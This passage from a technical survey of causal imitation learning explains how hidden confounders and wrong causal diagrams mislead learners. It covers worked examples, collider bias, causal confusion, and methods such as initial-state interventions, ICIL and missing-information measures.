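Causal-DQN surpassed the expert in seven of the games. In Gopher, the expert tracked the gopher through its tunnels, which the mask hid from Causal-DQN. Causal-DQN instead waited near the centre of the screen until the gopher began to dig its way out, and scored 7,327 points to the expert's 5,481.

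Confounding explains less of the gap between the learners than the table suggests. The DQN that played the masked games itself had no confounded data, yet its average score was only slightly higher than those of the two DQNs trained on the expert's steps. Li and colleagues stopped training after a million steps and note that this learner usually begins to improve only after three million. Causal-DQN also assigns low values to actions that the expert seldom takes, so it stays close to the expert's behaviour. That alone could account for much of its success. Comparing it with a behavioural clone would show how much, but the table doesn't include one. The equation also assumes that the hidden variable is drawn afresh at every step, whereas the opponent's position in Pong carries over from frame to frame. The guarantee therefore doesn't strictly cover these games, although the results are encouraging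 evidence for the algorithm.

*Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (2026) extends the equation to continuous control, where it supplies extra rewards that guide the learner during training.

Bounds can also save effort when the imitator can experiment. In what Bareinboim and colleagues call causal offline-to-online learning, the agent first learns what it can from confounded records and then refines its policy by acting. In the two-action example, x = 0 can't succeed more than 81% of the time. If trials had shown that x = 1 succeeds more often than that, the imitator could have ruled out x = 0 without trying it. The true rates are 60% and 70%, so the bounds rule out neither action and the imitator has to try both.

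## When the diagram is missing or wrong

CAIL-R and CAIL-T still need a partial diagram that shows whether the hidden variable affects the reward or the next state. In most experiments so far, the researchers knew this because they had built the environment. Anyone working from ordinary recordings needs other evidence, because the recordings fit several diagrams equally well.

### One log, three processes

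In the log from the two-action example, the expert takes x = 1 in half of the cases, and the good state follows 84% of the time after x = 1 and 62% of the time after x = 0. Each of the following processes produces exactly these frequencies.

| Process | How the expert chooses | What the good state depends on | Good state if the imitator sets x = 1 | Good state if the imitator sets x = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
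| Original example | Mostly follows U | U and the action | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| No confounding | Flips a private coin | The action alone | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Action has no effect | Copies a hidden coin V | V alone (0.84 if V = 1, 0.62 if V = 0) | 0.73 | 0.73 |

The original example and two variants of it look the same to an observer and differ only in what happens when somebody acts. Bareinboim and colleagues sort causal questions into seeing, doing and imagining, and these processes match in seeing but differ in doing. The diagram of the original process has an arrow x → s' and a two-headed arrow between x and s', and the imitator should choose x = 0. Without confounding, only the arrow x → s' remains, and the imitator should choose x = 1. If the action has no effect, only the two-headed arrow remains, and the imitator's choice makes no difference.

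The expert's policy raises the same difficulty. Shao and colleagues limit how long the noise in the recorded actions lasts because otherwise nobody could tell the noise apart from what the expert intended.

Recording more variables helps to some extent, because causal discovery algorithms can then rule out some diagrams. These algorithms search for diagrams whose implied independences match those in the data. In the version of the two-action example with a mediator m, an analyst might draw only x → m → s'. This diagram implies that the outcome is independent of the action given m. In the log, however, the good state follows m = 1 in 87% of cases if the expert took x = 1 and in 23% if the expert took x = 0, so the diagram is wrong.

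The analyst can repair the diagram in two ways. With a hidden common cause of x and s', the front-door formula gives effects of 0.60 and 0.70. With a direct arrow x → s' and no hidden cause, the effects are the observed 0.84 and 0.62. Both repairs fit the log, but they lead to different choices of action.

### What two drawing errors cost

Suppose the analyst leaves out the two-headed arrow between x and s' and treats 0.84 and 0.62 as the effects of the actions. As the first section showed, this error lowers the imitator's chance of a good outcome by ten percentage points in a single decision. The relative loss grows in longer tasks. Consider a task that repeats this decision ten times, with U drawn independently each time, and succeeds only if all ten outcomes are good. The planner always chooses x = 1 and predicts success in 0.84^10, or 17.5%, of attempts. It actually succeeds in 0.60^10,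 or 0.6%, while always choosing x = 0 would succeed in 2.8%.

Adjusting for a variable that should be left out can also reverse a conclusion. Suppose a physician gives a drug to 90% of patients whose families ask for it and to 10% of the others. A specialist writes a note if the family asks for the drug or the patient is severely ill. Half of the families ask, half of the patients are severely ill, and requests are independent of severity. The log contains the note but not the family's request or the patient's severity. Without the drug, 90% of mild cases and 30% of severe cases recover, and the drug lowers both rates by ten percentage points.

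| Recovery rate | With the drug | Without the drug |
|---|---|---|
| True effect of setting the treatment | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Recorded frequencies, no adjustment | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Backdoor formula with the note as adjustment set | 0.56 | 0.49 |

The note is a collider on the path

drug ← family's request → note ← severity → recovery,

so adjusting for the note opens the path. Patients who have a note but didn't get the drug mostly had no request from the family, so the specialist must have written about a severe illness. As a result, 91% of them are severely ill, compared with 53% of the patients who have a note and did get the drug. The harmful drug then appears to help by seven points.

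An analyst could easily make this mistake, because the specialist writes the note before treatment and it predicts both treatment and recovery. The analyst couldn't detect the mistake from the log, because the same frequencies would arise if the note itself influenced both prescription and recovery and there were no hidden confounders. In that case the adjusted figures would be right and the drug would help.

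### Finding out which inputs the expert used

Experiments can supply some of the missing knowledge, such as which of the recorded inputs the expert responds to. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with a camera that films both the road and the dashboard of a car. A light on the dashboard comes on when the driver brakes. The clone learns to brake only when the light is on, and this rule predicts the recorded actions well but fails on the road. A clone trained with the dashboard masked drives well.

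This setting has no hidden confounder. The pedestrian and the light are both visible in the image, and the log also records the variables that link them, the previous state and action. Recorded transitions therefore satisfy causal consistency, and the expert's policy is a function of recorded inputs. The clone goes wrong because the light and the driver's reasons for braking nearly always occur together in the demonstrations, so few examples show which of them matters. With a hidden confounder, there may be no set of recorded inputs that is sufficient for imitating the expert.

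De Haan and colleagues added the previous action to the inputs in five control tasks and video games. In Pong, the clone with the extra input predicted held-out expert actions better but scored lower when it played. As in the confounded mazes discussed earlier, tests under the conditions of the demonstrations can hide such faults. De Haan and colleagues point to a similar pattern in Wang and colleagues' results from a realistic driving game, with and without the car's past positions as input.

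| | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on held-out data (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.9 | 269.0 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

They regard this as strong evidence that causal confusion is common in realistic settings. But a hidden context could produce the same pattern, because a cloned policy that treats its own past actions as evidence of what the expert knew also performs worse when given a history.

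Causal discovery from the log fails here because the algorithms assume faithfulness, which means that the data contain no independences beyond those the diagram implies. In MountainCar, the car's state follows deterministically from the previous state and action, so once those are known, it adds no information about the expert's action, even though the expert responds to it. Each of the three inputs shares between 0.38 and 0.71 bits of information with the expert's action. Given the previous state and action, the two true causes share only 0.013 and 0.019 bits, and the irrelevant input shares 0.027. An algorithm would therefore classify none of the three as a cause.

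The alternative is to experiment:

1. Train one network with randomly chosen inputs masked, so that it contains a policy for each of the 2^n subsets of n inputs.
2. Score some of these policies. Either the expert labels the states on which they disagree most, or the imitator runs them and records the total reward of each episode.
3. Estimate by linear regression how much each input contributes to the score, and keep the best subset.

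Running the policies identified the true causes in MountainCar and in Hopper, a simulated robot, within tens of episodes. The extra input did not hurt GAIL's performance, but GAIL needed about 1,500 episodes to do as well on Hopper. Querying the expert also worked on these two tasks, with far fewer queries than DAgger, but was ineffective on the Atari games. The method also depends on each input describing one thing. Mixing MountainCar's inputs by a random rotation lowered the reward after 20 expert queries from −140 to −165.

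Each kind of experiment has a limitation. Recorded demonstrations normally come without rewards, and running dozens of policies that rely on the wrong variables is unacceptable on a public road.

### Choosing where the expert starts

Researchers can also experiment while collecting the demonstrations, as Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) do in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*. They start each demonstration from a randomly chosen state and then test every observed feature. They keep a feature if some variable of the starting state is related both to the feature in the first frame and to the expert's actions over the next H steps, and mask it otherwise.

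A brake light fails this test because no driver has yet acted in the first frame, so the light is unrelated to the randomly chosen starting state. The random choice matters because, in ordinary recordings, whatever determined the starting state might also have determined the irrelevant feature, which would make the two look related.

Pfrommer and colleagues prove that, with enough demonstrations, the procedure never masks a feature that the expert uses, although it may keep some that the expert ignores. The proof assumes that the causal structure stays the same over time, that the expert reacts within H steps, and that the expert uses only features derived from the physical state. In experiments, the researchers added a coloured square to a pole-balancing task and a moving dot to a robot-arm task, each displaying the previous action. In the pole-balancing task, the policy performed nearly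 as well as one for which they had covered the square by hand. In the robot-arm task a gap remained, probably because the network split the images into features imperfectly.

This procedure also assumes that the irrelevant features are visible. It would not help in the two-action example, where every episode already starts from the same state and U still affects both the action and the outcome.

### Comparing several environments

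When experiments are impossible, differences between environments may substitute for them. Bica, Jarrett and van der Schaar (2023), in *Invariant Causal Imitation Learning for Generalizable Policies*, use demonstrations from at least two environments. They assume that the expert responds to an underlying state s that behaves the same way in every environment, and that only irrelevant features differ. They also explicitly assume no hidden confounders.

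The ICIL algorithm splits each observation into an estimate of s and a remainder specific to the environment. It trains the estimate to help predict the next observation, to share as little information as possible with the remainder, and to prevent a classifier from telling which environment the observation came from. ICIL then trains the policy to clone the expert's actions from this estimate, penalizing actions that would lead to observations unlike the expert's.

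Bica and colleagues tested ICIL on intensive care records, where the task was to decide when to put a patient on a ventilator. They added artificial variables that matched the clinician's action with probability 0.1 in one training environment, 0.2 in the other and 0.8 in the test environment. ICIL agreed with the clinicians in 85.5% of test cases, compared with 78.3% for an ordinary clone and 79.4% for the best of the other methods.

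All three environments came from the same database, so the patients were much alike in each. Real hospitals differ in how sick their patients are, so a classifier could identify the hospital by the severity of its cases. Training would then remove severity from the estimate of s, even though clinicians rely on it. The paper's assumptions exclude this case by requiring s to have the same distribution in every environment.

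Agreement between environments doesn't rule out hidden confounding. If two hospitals have the same mix of U and experts who respond to it in the same way, the misleading 0.84 and 0.62 will appear in both logs. If U equals 1 for 80% of patients in the second hospital, the figures in its log will be 0.88 and 0.66 instead. An analyst can infer from the difference that something unrecorded has changed, but can't recover from these figures the true effects in the second hospital, which are 0.78 for x = 1 and 0.76 for x = 0.

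### Measuring what the record leaves out

Inconsistent choices by an expert can also suggest that something is missing from the data. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which doctors give treatment A to the 25% of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to the rest, but the dataset omits blood pressure. Using ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, one may conclude that B is better and that the doctors are wrong a quarter of the time. If one trusts the doctors, it is more plausible that they saw something the dataset lacks.

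Benac and colleagues measure how much unrecorded information would make the expert's choices look optimal. They first fit a reward function R0 to the recorded states and actions and then freeze it. In a second phase, each episode may have its own reward

R(s, x) = R0(s, x) + Σ over k of κ(s, μk) · z(k, x),

where κ(s, μk) is large when s is close to a chosen point μk and fades with distance. The coefficients z differ from episode to episode, and training penalises their size. The average total size of z per episode is the measure of missing information, and the points with large coefficients show in which states the expert's choices need it.

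In simulated navigation tasks, the measure was 1.2 or 1.1 when the expert knew one hidden bit, and 2.7 when two independent bits determined the route. For intensive care patients with low blood pressure, it was 13.7 when the imitator's only input was the time, 13.6 when variables that barely predict treatment were added, and 5.6 when the input included all the recorded variables.

With all recorded variables, agreement with the clinicians rose from 63% to 89% in the second phase. This figure overstates the method's performance, because training fits z to the same actions that the model must reproduce, and each patient has up to 120 coefficients. The comparison with earlier methods, which reached 50 to 60%, is therefore probably not fair.

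Even a large value does not establish confounding, because the measure depends only on how the expert chooses actions, not on what determines the next state. It would be the same for all three processes in the first table of this section, since they produce the same log. A physician's habit of prescribing one drug would raise the value, and so would an unrecorded symptom that influences the prescription. The habit is harmless if it affects the patient only through the prescription, and it could even serve as an instrument. The symptom biases the estimated transitions if it also affects recovery. The measure cannot distinguish these cases, so someone who knows the ward has to judge which one applies.

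### World models without a given graph

Other work tries to learn the dynamics and the diagram together. Ghosh (2026), in *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations*, considers several agents acting at once. A model of traffic might, for instance, attribute a car's movement to the car beside it when both were reacting to a green light. The method needs no diagram at the start, but it does need demonstrations in which the experts sometimes act at random:

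P(x | s) = (1 − σ) · πE(x | s) + σ · ζ(x),

where ζ is a distribution unrelated to the circumstances, such as a uniform one, and σ sets its share. A discovery algorithm for time series then looks for links from one step to the next, and the neural network that predicts the next state gives more weight to inputs with a significant link.

Ghosh assumes that agents' hidden intentions affect the next state only through the agents' actions. The transitions are therefore unconfounded once all actions are recorded, and backdoor adjustment over the other agents' actions identifies the effect of one agent's action. The method does not cover hidden variables that, like U, affect the outcome directly.

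Random actions help in that case too, but the log has to mark them. Suppose the expert in the two-action example acts at random half of the time and the log doesn't mark those actions. The observed transition probabilities are then 0.72 for x = 1 and 0.66 for x = 0, so the worse action still looks better. The order is correct only if more than about 69% of the actions are random. If the log marks the random actions, those records alone give 0.60 for x = 1 and 0.70 for x = 0, whatever their share of the data. About 50 of them with x = 1 would usually be enough to distinguish 0.60 from the observed 0.84 and so expose the confounding. An 80% chance of detecting which action is better requires about 350 random trials of each.

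In simulations of three coordination tasks, a larger share of random actions led to more accurate diagrams. It also reduced the prediction error by up to a factor of 100 when the agents later followed an adversarial policy. Across 1,240 trained models, those with more accurate diagrams also made better predictions, but this correlation disappeared among models trained with the same share of random actions. A model without any diagram did equally well on the same data, so the improvement came from the random actions.

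In a stretched version of one task in which agents saw only part of the scene, the diagram cut the error to 0.53 times that of the model without a diagram. A deliberately corrupted diagram was worse than none and raised the median error by a factor of 1.16 to 17.9, depending on the task. Random actions can also disrupt the cooperation that the demonstrations are supposed to show, and Ghosh advises against using them uniformly outside simulation without a separate safety layer.

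### What is realistically available

Some parts of a diagram can be tested with the logged data, others can be tested only by intervening, and the rest depend on knowledge of the task.

| Question | Recorded data | Experiment | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the expert take every action in every recorded situation? | A count answers it | Can add the missing actions | Not needed |
| Does an instrument shift the action? | A comparison of frequencies answers it | Not needed | Not needed |
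| Is it right to leave out an arrow between two recorded variables? | Can refute the diagram but not confirm it | Set one variable and observe the other | Knowledge of the mechanism |
| Which recorded inputs does the expert use? | Unreliable if the inputs occur together | Query the expert or choose the starting states | Interviews and written protocols |
| Does a hidden variable affect both the action and what follows? | No general test | Randomise some actions and mark them | Knowledge of what the expert saw |
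| Does an instrument affect the outcome only through the action? | Tests such as that of Zeng and colleagues reject some invalid instruments | Vary the instrument while holding the action fixed | Knowledge of the mechanism |
| How strongly does a hidden variable influence the expert? | No test | Record the variable for a sample of cases | A limit such as Γ |

The intensive care data of Benac and colleagues include 14 clinical variables, the time, and the treatment chosen (none, a drug that raises blood pressure, fluids, or both), but not bedside assessments or other knowledge about the individual patient. Clinicians can say what they look at before prescribing and whether it also bears on recovery. That is enough to decide whether to draw a two-headed arrow, but it gives little idea of how strong the confounding is.

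Experiments are much harder to arrange in a hospital. Nobody can assign a patient's starting condition, and randomising treatments requires a clinical trial. Bica and colleagues could not run their policy on patients, so they scored it by its agreement with clinicians. Such agreement does not guarantee good results, as the tail-light example showed.

Developers who collect their own driving data are in a better position because they know which sensors the car carries and that a dashboard light does not slow it down. They can also mask part of the image, ask the driver to label a difficult scene, or restart a simulator from any position. These options are unavailable if the data are drone recordings of strangers, whom nobody can ask what they saw or heard. A simulator, however, contains only the hidden influences that its designers thought of.

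As in the graphical tests for copying, the analyst should draw any arrow that neither an experiment nor knowledge of the task can rule out. In the example of the specialist's note, the diagram should therefore include the note's hidden causes and arrows from the note to both the prescription and the recovery. No adjustment set is then valid, because ignoring the note leaves it as a common cause, and adjusting for it opens the path through the family's request and the severity of the illness. The analyst can still use the bounds from the previous section, which put the recovery rate between 25% and 75% with the drug and between 30% and 80% without it. These ranges contain the figures from both readings of the note, so they don't show whether the drug helps.
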